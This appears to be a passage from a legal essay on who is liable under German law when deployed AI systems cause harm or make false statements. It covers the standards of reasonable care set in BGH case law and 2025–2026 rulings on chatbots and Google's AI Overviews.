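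Wagner's argument starts from the premise that a person using an autonomous system, unlike one using an ordinary machine, loses most of their influence over its behaviour. The driver of a conventional car chooses its speed and direction, but in a fully autonomous car the former driver is a passenger, and bus passengers are not liable for the bus driver's accidents. The manufacturer designed the system and can keep improving it through updates, so liability gives the manufacturer a reason to make it safer. A deployer who cannot prevent harm by taking more care could respond to strict liability only by using the system less. Wagner thinks the manufacturer can also reduce use by charging more for heavier use, much as motor insurers do.

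This argument is persuasive for cars, whose makers must prevent passengers from interfering. The strongest reply is that few deployers have as little control as a passenger. Hacker notes that a business using an AI agent sets the agent's purpose, when and where it works, and the surroundings in which it operates, and can withdraw it at any moment. When a business puts a general-purpose chatbot next to a shelf of bleach, the chatbot's provider did not make that choice. Victims also tend to find it easier to enforce a claim against the business they dealt with than against a distant manufacturer. Pricing by use works only if the manufacturer can measure the use, which the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot do.

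Wagner answers part of this, since he argues against strict liability and states that users of AI remain liable for fault. A shop that puts an untested chatbot beside dangerous goods has been careless, so his argument does not protect it. Hacker thinks that any strict liability should fall on the manufacturer, who can best control the risk while developing the system. Their positions are therefore closer than the labels "manufacturer liability" and "deployer liability" suggest. Neither would release the clinic from checking whether the tool suits its patients, or the provider from responsibility for the model.

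The main disagreement is over who should bear harm that occurs even though the deployer was careful. Wagner would leave it with the manufacturer, or with the victim if the product was not defective. Writers who compare AI systems with employees would often make the deployer pay.

### AI as a human helper

Hacker imagines a cleaning company that sends a robot to a customer's flat. A €500 vase stands on a table whose base looks like the trunk and branches of a tree. The robot's neural network mistakes the table for a real tree further away, so the robot knocks into it. Nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. If an employee had bumped into the table, the company would be liable under § 278. If the vacuum cleaner had exploded, the customer would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer. Because the robot is like both an employee and a piece of equipment, Hacker would choose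 between the two rules according to its autonomy.

If the robot adapts to new situations and works without supervision, or with a human stepping in only at isolated points, he would treat it like a member of staff and apply § 278 by analogy. If it needs constant guidance and correction, he treats it as a tool and asks whether the human supervisor was careless. Even a fully autonomous robot counts only as a product if it explodes because of bad soldering.

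Since a machine cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, Hacker asks whether the same conduct would have been careless in a human. A robot that knocks over a clearly visible table fails this test, but one that tears a thin sheet of foil painted to look like a stone wall passes if a careful human cleaner would also have been fooled. He concedes that the test gives companies no legal incentive to build a robot that can spot the foil. Comparing the robot with technical standards for its type would avoid this problem, but in 2018 he found no standards precise enough.

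Several German writers reject the analogy between machines and staff on the ground that a machine cannot act or be at fault. They argue that fault requires a real alternative, which a trained system never has because it picks whichever option its mathematical function rates best. Hacker replies that many criminal lawyers regard human freedom to act otherwise as an assumption too, and that the law makes it for practical reasons. This answers the philosophical objection better than the legal one, which is that strict liability in Germany comes from statutes on particular dangers. A court that treated machine errors as staff errors would come close to adding another such rule without parliament. Zech considers the analogy unnecessary, since lawyers can judge even very powerful systems as tools.

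The analogy would change less in tort. Hacker also supports applying § 831 to sufficiently autonomous systems, but he writes that the company could normally avoid liability under that section by showing that it or the manufacturer had regularly tested that type of system under real conditions and responded properly to known faults. Tests must be more frequent when the possible injury is more likely or more serious. He finds that the company's ordinary duties under § 823(1) lead to the same results, except that § 831 spares the victim from proving fault. That difference could decide the case for the visitor to the hardware chain's website, who has no contract and no access to the chain's test records.

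The legal theorist Gunther Teubner goes further and would give software agents a limited legal capacity, just enough for them to count as someone's assistants. The business that uses them would be liable for their wrongful decisions, even if it could prove that it had selected them carefully. Wagner objects to electronic persons, an idea that the European Parliament floated in 2017, because a machine with legal personality but no money would let manufacturers and deployers shift their losses onto victims. That objection does not apply to Teubner's proposal, which keeps the business itself liable.

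The more serious difficulty is that § 831 lets employers clear themselves even when a human employee caused the harm, so judges would have to explain why a business should be held more strictly liable for its software than for its staff. Hacker, who supports the analogy, also holds that only the legislature should introduce liability without any equivalent of fault. Unless it does, a stranger injured by a deployer's AI system has to show which precaution the deployer should have taken.

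## How much care is owed: what is possible and reasonable

German tort law does not require anyone to prevent every accident. *Schadensersatz nach Sturz in Geschäftsräumen* (BGH, 25 October 2022, VI ZR 1283/20) restates the standard of care from the court's settled case law. The case concerned a customer who fell in a furniture store in Kiel in 2018, said she had slipped on a grape, and afterwards needed an artificial hip. The court called a general ban on endangering others "utopian". A danger can lead to liability only if someone who knows the field would see a real possibility of injury. The person responsible must then take the precautions that a sensible and conscientious member of the trade may consider sufficient, so far as they are reasonable in the circumstances.

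According to the store, a cleaning firm cleaned that area thoroughly every morning and inspected it every hour. The store's own employees checked the firm's work, walked past every ten to fifteen minutes and had instructions to report anything on the floor, and one cleaner was always on call. The BGH held that this routine, if the store had really followed it, was enough. The store did not have to ensure that no grape ever lay on the floor, since visitors bring food with them. (The judges still sent the case back, because the appeal court had made the customer prove that the store had not followed its routine.)

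Deploying a chatbot is like keeping a store floor safe. The deployer knows that the chatbot will sooner or later produce something it should not, though not what or when, and needs a routine that a careful business would think good enough. Common practice in the trade does not settle what is good enough, because the standard is what a conscientious member of the trade *may* consider sufficient. A court could find sweeping once a day too little even if every store in Kiel did it.

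### The slide and the cherry stone

On 17 May 1985 a 22-month-old boy slipped under the rail of a playground slide and fell at least 1.5 metres onto asphalt concrete, injuring his head and shoulders. The city that ran the playground argued that the slide had stood there since 1964 without a comparable accident, and that the boy's father should have watched him better. The BGH (1988) upheld an award of DM 8,000 against the city (1 March 1988, VI ZR 190/87). Because small children often fall off play equipment, the judges regarded a surface that softens falls from that height as an elementary requirement. The precautions had to suit the youngest children likely to use the slide, and even if the city had expected nobody under three, its sign allowed all children up to twelve.

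In the second case, which Rüfner (2012) uses for teaching in *Gesetzliche Schuldverhältnisse*, a customer bit on a stone in a cherry pastry and broke off part of a canine tooth. The BGH refused the claim (17 March 2009, VI ZR 176/08). The baker could have guaranteed a pastry without stones only by pressing the cherries through a fine sieve, which would have left him with juice, or by examining every cherry. The judges held that he could not fairly be expected to do this. They also thought it unnecessary, because a cherry stone is not the kind of grave danger to health that a baker must remove however much effort it takes, and because customers know that cherries have stones. The court applied the Product Liability Act, but the safety people may expect under that Act is judged by the same standard as a manufacturer's safety duty in tort.

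Both accidents were foreseeable, but the outcomes differ for three reasons. Sand under a slide leaves the slide as useful as before, whereas sieving out cherry stones would ruin the pastry. A fall on the head can do far worse damage than a cherry stone. Finally, an adult can chew carefully, but a toddler cannot judge the danger of falling on asphalt.

### What counts as possible

In April 2003 two side airbags in a BMW went off without a collision. The driver said that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, that the airbags had injured his carotid artery, and that he had then suffered a stroke. An expert explained that carmakers could fit ultrasonic sensors around the car to confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The Oberlandesgericht in Jena still dismissed the claim, holding that such systems were elaborate, expensive and not the state of the art.

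The BGH's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) set that judgment aside (16 June 2009, VI ZR 107/08). A precaution is possible if specialists have a solution that is ready for practical use, which for a carmaker normally means ready for series production. Designs that exist only on paper or are still being tested do not count. The standard is the latest state of science and technology, which industry practice can lag behind. The Jena judges had contradicted themselves, because a measure that is technically possible cannot lie beyond the state of technology. They had also not established the facts needed to decide whether the sensors were too expensive, so the BGH sent the case back to them.

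If no available precaution removes a risk, a court still has to ask whether the product should be on the market. The BGH weighs the kind, extent and likelihood of the risk against the product's benefit.

These rules concern manufacturers. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, an article on mistakes that people and AI systems make together, Mayrhofer (2025) sees no reason not to apply them to businesses that provide services as well. That seems right, provided that only precautions the business can take itself count as possible. A hospital, for example, cannot redesign the software it buys, but it can choose a different system, restrict its use or have a doctor check the results.

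### What counts as reasonable

The care owed depends first on the size of the danger. In the airbag case, the BGH held that a manufacturer must do more when its product poses serious risks to life or health than when it threatens only property damage or minor injuries. Courts weigh the danger against the economic effects of a precaution, including production costs, consumer habits, the sales prospects of the safer version and the relation between costs and benefits. In a case about gritting, the BGH (2019) repeated that the duty exists to remove real dangers, not mere inconvenience (VI ZR 184/18). The duty therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours and causes someone a wasted journey.

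Likelihood matters too, but an accident-free record is limited evidence of safety. Twenty-one years without a serious fall did not help the city, because anyone could see that children might fall from the slide. Likewise, a lack of complaints about a chatbot does little to help its deployer if the chatbot answers questions about medicines and nobody has checked its answers.

People must look after themselves where they can see the danger. The OLG Hamm held in September 2025 that someone responsible for a change in ground level need only protect people against dangers that go beyond the usual risk and that users can neither foresee nor readily notice (7 U 25/25, reported in the court's digest of its decisions, the *Rechtsprechungsübersicht*, 2026). A step may need securing in the dark but not in daylight. In a case about meat, the Amtsgericht München (2015) cited the cherry-stone ruling and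 observed that even a moderately educated consumer knows that meat comes from an animal.

The same argument helps an AI deployer less. A patient who asks a chatbot for a dose cannot tell a wrong answer from a correct one, because both are equally fluent and the patient does not already know the dose. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is closer to knowing that pastries sometimes contain something hard than to seeing the stone in one.

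The courts require more care towards children. The BGH (1995) held that warning signs with a lightning arrow on railway wagons were not enough to alert children to the overhead line (VI ZR 34/94). The operator of a dangerous installation cannot rely on children staying away if the place tempts them to play and they cannot easily recognise the danger. The courts similarly protect adults who cannot protect themselves, once their condition is apparent. The BGH (2021) held that a care home which can recognise a risk of self-harm must not put a resident with dementia, whose actions are unpredictable, in an upstairs room with windows that are easy to reach and open (III ZR 168/19). The home owes no special precautions if there are no concrete signs of such a risk.

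The standard is still objective. The OLG Hamm bases it on the most vulnerable users, and considers what the injured person knew only when deciding whether that person was partly to blame. A deployer that opens a chatbot to everyone, with no age limit, is in much the same position as the city with its sign. If children are likely to use the chatbot, the precautions have to suit children.

### Technical standards

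A private association, the Deutsches Institut für Normung, publishes Germany's best-known technical standards, the DIN standards, as recommendations. They are not law, but courts use them. At the time of the slide accident, a DIN standard called for grass, sand or fine shingle under equipment of that height. The BGH held that such standards are particularly suitable for determining what safety requires because they reflect the recognised rules of technology. The city pointed out, too late in the proceedings, that similar slides had stayed in use after the standard appeared. The judges added that such a practice could not have excused the city anyway.

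A defendant who departs from a standard can still meet the duty in another way. Lazarus' *Deutsche Heime müssen eingeschränkte Bewohner schützen* (2019) reports that a care-home resident was scalded in the bath. She had always bathed alone without trouble, and the lower courts had dismissed her claim. The BGH held that the home had breached its duty (III ZR 113/18). The home had not followed the relevant DIN recommendation, which set a maximum water temperature of 43 degrees, and had not arranged for a carer to supervise the bath instead.

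Complying with a standard protects a defendant much less reliably than departing from one harms it. In the BGH's *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013, VI ZR 1/12), a hot-water appliance's "GS" safety mark and a passed spot test did not by themselves rule out the manufacturer's liability. Courts can also set a duty where no standard exists. In the case of the resident with dementia, the appeal judges had noted that no technical rules dealt with people climbing out of care-home windows, yet the BGH (2021) set its own rule.

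For AI, gaps of this kind will be common. Mayrhofer points out that written standards rarely cover every situation, especially when the technology changes quickly, and that even the AI Act, whose requirements are at most a minimum here, leaves open what it means for people to oversee a system "effectively". A deployer with a certificate can show that it took the problem seriously, but it will still have to explain why it ignored a danger that the certificate did not cover.

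### Psychology and economics in the courtroom

Mayrhofer's article covers systems whose output a person can accept or reject before it does any harm, such as software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. The business using the system, as distinct from the doctor, must choose and supervise its staff and equipment carefully. In her view, it must also organise how people and machines work together.

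In her account, knowledge from other disciplines enters the law through the terms "possible" and "reasonable". Computer science and psychology help to show which precautions reduce errors, and economics helps to show which are worth their cost. The BGH's wording supports her, since it refers to both specialist knowledge and economic effects. Judges have no training in these fields, though, and she concedes that they find such knowledge difficult to use in practice.

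Her main psychological examples concern people who trust a machine too much. Jussupow and colleagues asked physicians to make diagnoses from radiological data. The physicians were right about 77% of the time without advice and about 55% of the time with incorrect advice from an AI system. Some had based their first assessment on the advice. Novices tended to doubt themselves when the system disagreed, and physicians who checked only the system's answer often failed to look for evidence against it. Wrong advice seemed to mislead physicians less when they had already formed their own view.

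Liel and Zalmanson chose a task with almost no uncertainty, in which people said which of three items was as long as a fourth. On their own, people were right about 98% of the time. They followed wrong advice in about 27% of the tasks if they believed it came from an AI system, and in about 19% if they believed it came from other people. They followed wrong advice less often when a second AI system gave correct advice, or when the researchers told them the task was highly significant.

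People can also trust a machine too little. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even when they had seen the model do better.

From this research Mayrhofer derives several measures that a business could take:

- have employees write down their own assessment before they see the system's;
- give them advice from more than one AI system;
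- train them in how people and machines reach their conclusions, so that in a disagreement they re-examine both;
- tell them how well the system performs, how important the task is and what the organisation expects of them;
- make sure that the system's reasoning is understandable to someone without technical training.

She rules out measures that rely on deception. An employee might trust an AI system more if the employer hid the system's past errors or pretended that its advice came from a colleague, but a business is generally not obliged, and often not allowed, to do this.

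A court could demand some measures more readily than others. Writing down a first opinion takes a minute and needs no new technology, so a clinic would find it hard to call this impossible or unreasonable. The case for requiring a second AI system is weaker, because the researchers made sure that the second system in the experiment was right, whereas two real systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The evidence also varies with the task. Mayrhofer cites a study of school board decisions about employing teachers that found no sign of excessive trust in algorithms. A claimant would therefore need an expert to show that the measure works in a setting like the defendant's.

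To decide what is reasonable, Mayrhofer starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. She draws three conclusions for AI:

- The same precaution is a lighter burden for a wealthy market leader than for a start-up, so courts should expect more of the leader. They should compare groups of firms, however, and not accept one firm's personal shortcomings as an excuse.
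- Human control reduces the probability of harm most when the person and the machine look at different things. If both judge in the same way, a second look adds little.
- The size of the harm depends on the use. An error in a machine translation matters more in instructions for a medicine than in a Christmas card.

Her first conclusion needs a limit. A patient's lungs are as valuable in a small practice as in a university hospital, and the BGH's emphasis on life and health suggests that a practice that cannot afford to use a dangerous tool safely should not use it. Mayrhofer also warns that a precaution can create its own risk. Training gives employees experience with a system, and if the system works well, using it can become routine and lead them to trust it carelessly.

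### A careful human, the best system or the state of the art?

Showing that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a person would is an incomplete defence, because the safety duty concerns what the deployer did. Deployers will often make this argument, and in many fields the comparison is accurate. Mayrhofer's examples include diagnosing diseases and predicting loan defaults. But a business whose software errs less often than its staff has still been careless if it left out a cheap precaution that would have prevented the injury. Machines also make mistakes that people would not, and a better average does not help someone injured by one. For example, alterations to a road sign that are invisible to the human eye can mislead an AI driver.

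The standard of a careful human is more useful as a minimum. Someone who asks a pharmacy about a dose expects a pharmacist's care, and there seems little reason to let the pharmacy lower that standard by replacing the pharmacist with software.

The BGH requires a safer alternative only if it is ready for use and its cost is reasonable. Under that test, keeping an old model for a dangerous task would be difficult to defend when a clearly safer one costs about the same. Requiring every deployer to use the best system available would be too strict, because better models appear every few months and a deployer would be in breach whenever a competitor bought one.

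The remaining standard, the state of the art applied to the deployer's own precautions, fits the case law best. It can be stricter for deployers than for manufacturers. A product's design has to match the state of science and technology when it enters the market, and afterwards the manufacturer has only the separate duty to monitor the product. The city put up its slide in 1964, well before the DIN standard appeared, but was still liable in 1985 for not having replaced the asphalt. The BGH left open whether owners of existing equipment get time to adapt, since more than eight years was too long in any case. A business that leaves a chatbot running is in the city's position, but it can change a setting far faster than a city can resurface a playground, so any time it gets to adapt would probably be much shorter.

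### The pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year (all figures here are invented). Ten answers give a wrong dose, one in ten of those injures someone, and each injury causes a loss of €20,000. The expected harm is one injury, or €20,000, a year.

The pharmacy could buy a filter that compares every dose with the official information on the medicine. It costs €8,000 a year and stops 90% of the wrong answers. Employees could instead review every answer before it goes out, at €1 each, or €100,000 a year. Reviewing only the 5,000 answers that mention a dose would cost €5,000. The table assumes that reviewers never miss a mistake.

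| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | €8,000 | €18,000 | +€10,000 |
| Review of every answer, no filter | €100,000 | €20,000 | −€80,000 |
| Review of dosage answers, no filter | €5,000 | €20,000 | +€15,000 |
| Review of every answer, filter in place | €100,000 | €2,000 | −€98,000 |
| Review of dosage answers, filter in place | €5,000 | €2,000 | −€3,000 |

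The most expensive precaution is never worth its price, even if reviewers catch every error. Reviewing the dosage answers is the best choice if the pharmacy has done nothing yet, but it costs more than it saves once the filter has removed most of the danger. The cost of each precaution therefore has to be compared with the harm that remains after the others. The experiments on trust in machines matter here because reviewers may approve whatever the chatbot writes. If they catch fewer than three in four wrong doses as a result, the filter becomes the better choice.

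On these figures, a pharmacy with a filter could take no further precautions and accept one injury every ten years. A German court might well require more. According to Mayrhofer, judges do tend to weigh costs against benefits without mentioning Hand, but she regards the economic test as a starting point that may need to be supplemented, for instance with social considerations. The BGH lists the relation of costs to benefits as one factor among several, and a defendant must do more when life and health are in danger.

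The sum of €20,000 is also a poor measure of an injury. It is the average amount a court would award, so it understates the harm when a wrong dose kills a patient. The formula gives equal weight to a euro the pharmacy saves and a euro a patient loses, although the patient did not choose the risk and may never recover the money. With the filter in place, reviewing the dosage answers costs €50,000 for each injury prevented, which a court could consider reasonable for a business that gives medical advice. Reviewing all 100,000 answers would cost €1 million per injury prevented, nearly all of it spent on reading answers about things like opening hours and hand cream. The pharmacy would then have a good chance of succeeding with the same argument as the baker.

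Judges will rarely have such figures. They decide a case about one patient and one wrong answer, usually with an expert's opinion and whatever records the pharmacy kept, and they ask what a conscientious pharmacist would have done. The pharmacy may then have to explain why the chatbot answered questions about doses instead of passing them to a pharmacist.

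## What German courts have decided about AI systems so far

A court can hold a deployer liable for an AI system's output on either of two grounds. It can treat the output as the deployer's own act, much as if an employee had typed it, or it can treat the system as a danger the deployer created and ask whether the deployer took the precautions that were possible and reasonable. If the output is false, having tested the system for a month is no defence on the first ground but may win the case on the second.

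In claims for an injunction, German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interferers. Unfair competition law, which regulates how businesses advertise and sell, similarly distinguishes between a misleading statement that is the business's own act and one that is someone else's act but that the business should have prevented, as in the eBay case of 2007. Most German courts that have ruled on AI output have treated it as the defendant's own act.

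### Two older rulings on search engines

Google is the defendant in more than half of the cases so far, and its main defence rests on two BGH judgments that predate generative AI.

The BGH's judgment of 14 May 2013 (VI ZR 269/12) concerned autocomplete, which proposes search words while a person types. Google had proposed "Scientology" and "fraud" next to a businessman's name. As LG München I (2026) summarised the reasoning, Google's part was not purely technical and passive, because its own program processed users' queries and formed the word combinations. Google was therefore responsible in principle for the proposals. But because the complaint was that Google had failed to prevent them, the BGH limited liability to what Google could reasonably have prevented. As a rule, Google had to act only once it knew of a possible infringement.

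The judgment of 27 February 2018 (VI ZR 489/16) gave ordinary search results more protection. The BGH reasoned that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages before listing them would threaten their existence. A search engine also usually has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it can hardly find out who is right. It therefore only has to act once it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

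The BGH combined the two grounds in its autocomplete ruling. It held Google responsible for the suggestions as Google's own, but still asked whether Google had breached a duty to check them. This has been awkward for courts that want to treat AI output simply as the defendant's own act.

### Company data, an operation and Grok

In February 2024, the Landgericht (LG) Kiel decided a case (6 O 151/23) about a business information platform that used software to collect notices from public registers and assign them to companies. The software had wrongly linked a family business to a notice that the register court was going to delete a company for lack of assets. The court treated the platform as a direct interferer because it had chosen to use the software and publish its results. The platform could not avoid responsibility by arguing that no human had taken part in the mistake.

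Software of that kind mostly sorts existing data, but in 2025 the courts turned to systems that write their own text. On 10 September the LG Frankfurt (2-06 O 271/25) decided a case that an association of doctors had brought over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The doctors relied on antitrust law, which forbids dominant companies from unfairly obstructing others. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* connects the case with the worry that people who find an answer in the summary no longer click through to the websites below it. The court accepted that a false overview could be an unlawful obstruction, but it refused an injunction because it did not consider the overview in question, about a cosmetic operation, false when read as a whole. This antitrust claim works only against dominant companies, so it can't be used against a clinic or a hardware chain.

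Two weeks later, on 23 September, the LG Hamburg (324 O 461/25) ruled on Grok, the chatbot on X, which had produced the false claim that a German association received government funding. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court held the operator liable for false statements that are publicly accessible. Grok's replies on X are public, so that condition was easy to meet. Most chatbots answer one person at a time, and the only known reader of a false statement is often the person it is about.

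### The cosmetic clinic in Hamm

The most useful decision for ordinary deployers is the judgment of the Oberlandesgericht (OLG) Hamm of 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25). The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments and is not a technology company. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a specialist (Facharzt), a title that requires recognised further training and an examination.

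On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. The website had never claimed that the two men were specialists, but it had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked at the company, which may explain the mistake.

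Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that published the judgment, sent the clinic a formal warning a week later. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once. It then added a prompt instruction to reply neutrally to any question containing the word "Facharzt", and a filter that suppresses the word in finished answers. It admitted the mistake but refused to sign a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition, and it did not pay the €260 the association wanted for the cost of the warning. The association sued. Suits of this kind begin at the OLG, so Hamm was the first court to hear the case.

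The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, that no human decision lay behind any single answer, and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also argued that its safety duty was limited and that a careful business would have had no reason to expect these answers. An outside firm had built the chatbot and, according to the clinic, had trained it only on the clinic's website texts, which contained nothing false about the two directors.

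The court rejected all of this. The Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading business acts, and an act is any conduct, including conduct by technical means. In 2021 the BGH had treated contracts that software assembled from a customer's answers as the work of the company offering the software (I ZR 113/20). The Hamm judges saw no legal difference between that software and the chatbot. They acknowledged that the contract software used text blocks written by people, which the chatbot perhaps did not. But in both cases a company had decided to use the software in a particular form, and no human took part after that.

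The judges found that the clinic could set the chatbot's limits, even if the chatbot was as autonomous as the clinic claimed. They took the repair as proof, since the clinic had easily stopped the false answers. They regarded the chatbot as only a technical means of talking to customers. The clinic was also responsible even though a contractor had built the system, because § 8(2) of the Act makes a business responsible for those it commissions.

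In unfair competition law, the safety duty applies to a business that creates a serious risk that others will break the rules, such as the operator of an online marketplace. The court held that the chatbot was not a third party in this sense, so the clinic had broken the rules itself. The autocomplete ruling did not help the clinic either, because it concerned liability as an interferer, which the BGH no longer applies to this kind of unfair competition.

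DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision that also refused to treat a company's chatbot as a third party. A passenger had relied on Air Canada's chatbot for the rules on bereavement fares, and a tribunal awarded him the difference in price. A German customer who lost money this way would normally need a contract to recover it, because tort law does not compensate for financial loss caused by carelessness.

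### What the clinic should have done before launch

Although they did not need to, the Hamm judges also considered whether the clinic would have won under the rules it relied on, and concluded that it would not.

The judges applied the usual test of possible and reasonable precautions. People considering cosmetic surgery have a strong interest in knowing whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported botched operations for years. The clinic knew this, since it advertised the titles of its other doctors. The standard in health care is especially strict. A careful business would therefore have expected the question and realised that a chatbot might invent the answer. The clinic easily corrected the chatbot after the warning, so it could reasonably have done so before the first launch.

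That last inference is sound here because the question was so obvious. Anyone testing a clinic's chatbot for an afternoon would ask about the doctors' qualifications. For an unusual question, an easy repair afterwards would prove very little. A filter for the word "Facharzt" is easy to write once someone has complained about that word, but no business can write a filter for every sentence a chatbot might invent. The repair also had a drawback, because a chatbot that may not use the word can no longer tell visitors about the clinic's real specialists.

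The court did not decide whether a deployer is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with a slanted question, because it found these questions neither slanted nor suggestive. That was generous to the claimant, since one of the questions was which specialist title the two men held, which presupposes that they held one. If this does not count as leading, any exception for slanted questions will be narrow. It would mainly protect deployers against people who try hard to extract a scandalous answer, not against customers who phrase things badly.

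The court prohibited the clinic from using the three titles for its directors and ordered it to pay the €260. The clinic may be a provider as well as a deployer because it commissioned the chatbot and offered it under its own name, but the court's reasoning does not depend on this.

### Google's overviews in Munich

Sixteen days later, LG München I decided a dispute between Google and two publishers (26 O 869/26). One runs an online shop for a group of twelve imprints, and the other, part of the same group, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026, searching for that phrase produced an AI Overview that began with "yes", accused the publishers of subscription traps, changing names and ignoring letters, and advised readers on what to do. The system had confused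 the publishers with other firms, and the first source it listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention them.

The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar text still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. In court, Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer and had received no notice of an obvious violation.

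The court held that Google was a direct interferer because the overview summarised and assessed pages in its own words and under its own headings, rather than just listing them. Several of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court then explained why neither BGH ruling applied:

- The search-engine ruling protects a service without which people could not use the internet. The list of links already does that job, and an overview is a convenience on top of it. Google also does not need to contact the authors of other websites to check an overview, because it can compare the text with the pages on which the text is based.
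- The autocomplete ruling was about proposed search words. An overview gives a complete answer to the search, after weighing and evaluating what other pages contain.
- Under the old rules, victims would fall into a gap. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false statement, and they could not make Google act unless the falsehood was obvious.

Google also argued that users know they have to check what an AI system tells them, and the court rejected this too. The court did not need to decide whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. It did say that a duty to check after a complaint should not be limited to obvious violations.

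Some of the sentences were opinions, which German law protects far more than factual claims. The judges gave these opinions less weight because they rested on false facts and because an algorithm had produced them, so they did not express anyone's conviction. Google's interest was mainly commercial. The publishers lost on two statements because they had not shown that one, about working with a debt collector, was false, and the other did not appear in the overviews. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

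By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the other firm. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had signed no undertaking and could not rule out that the system would produce the old text again. This makes it hard for any deployer of generative AI to avoid an injunction by fixing the system. The alternative is to sign a promise to pay a penalty if the text reappears, which is uncomfortable when the software's output varies.

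Grünecker, a firm of lawyers and patent attorneys, criticizes the decision in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It argues that search engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically, and doubts that putting the information into sentences should make the operator responsible for it. This is a fair objection to the part of the judgment about style and headings, but a weak one to the part about the invented link between the publishers and the other firms, because no website had made that link before Google's system did.

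The BGH's 2013 autocomplete ruling is a harder obstacle. The court regarded the suggested words as Google's own product but still required a breach of a duty to check. A higher court might find the difference between a suggested word and a finished answer decisive, or it might see only a difference of degree and ask what checks were reasonable. Google would have lost this case either way, because it had not checked even after the complaints.

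### Perfume in Berlin

On 1 June 2026 the LG Berlin II decided in Google's favour in a case brought by a seller of branded perfumes (52 O 62/26 eV). Users had asked Google for "Duftzwillinge", cheaper perfumes that smell like a famous one. According to LG Berlin II (2026), a general request produced an explanation of the term with examples of known sellers, and a request naming one of the claimant's brands produced a list of sellers with links to their sites. The system wrote each answer afresh, so the same request could produce different answers. The claimant saw the answers as Google using its trade marks to promote imitations.

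Under EU trade mark law, the claimant had to show that Google used the marks in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, gives the court's reasons for finding no such use. A reasonably observant user sees the AI text as a way of presenting search results and knows that Google does not sell perfume. The text reflected the ordinary results below it, linked each statement to its source, and did not indicate that Google was steering customers to particular sellers. According to kanzlei.biz's *KI-Suchergebnisse verletzen keine Markenrechte*, the unfair competition claims also failed, because Google and the claimant were not competitors.

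Grünecker sees a clear conflict between the Munich and Berlin decisions and prefers the Berlin view. SKW Schwarz thinks the two are compatible, which seems the better reading. A trade mark claim depends on whether a company used a sign to sell something, whereas a reputation claim depends on whether someone spread a falsehood, even if they were selling nothing. The facts also differed, since the perfume lists stayed close to their sources and the accusations against the publishers did not. The courts do disagree about how people read an AI Overview. The Munich court thought the average user sees an answer from Google, while the Berlin court thought the user sees a summary of what other websites contain. If other judges adopt the Berlin view in a reputation case, the outcome could change.

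### The wrong professor in Aachen

The most recent of these decisions, an order of the LG Aachen of 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26), concerns Google's AI Mode, the part of its search engine where an AI system writes longer answers. The claimant was a professor who had been a head physician at a university hospital until June. At the end of August a colleague told him what appeared in a search for his name together with "Freistellung" (release from duties). According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, the result read like a news report that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. All of this concerned another former senior employee of the hospital, and the newspaper articles linked as sources did not name the claimant.

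He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would do nothing. A lawyer's warning in mid-September also had no effect. Less than four weeks after the colleague's call, the court prohibited the three versions of the text he had complained about. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* notes that the court ruled without first hearing Google, which German courts may do in urgent cases. The court's reasoning had therefore not yet been tested against Google's arguments.

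The judges followed Munich in holding Google responsible for new statements that its system makes by combining sources. They added that checking had been possible and reasonable, and that Google knew of the mistake and had refused to act. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) quotes their view that Google only had to put the doctor's objections to its own AI for it to recognise the error. This is optimistic, because language models often accept an objection whether or not it is right, so a chatbot's change of mind is poor evidence that its first answer was wrong. Comparing the answer with the linked articles, the method suggested in Munich, would have shown the error, because the articles did not name the doctor.

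The defendants in Hamm, Munich and Aachen would have lost on either ground. The clinic had not tested an obvious question, and Google had not checked after specific complaints. No German court has yet published a decision on the harder case, where a deployer tests properly and reacts promptly but its system still invents something damaging.

### On the way to the Federal Court of Justice

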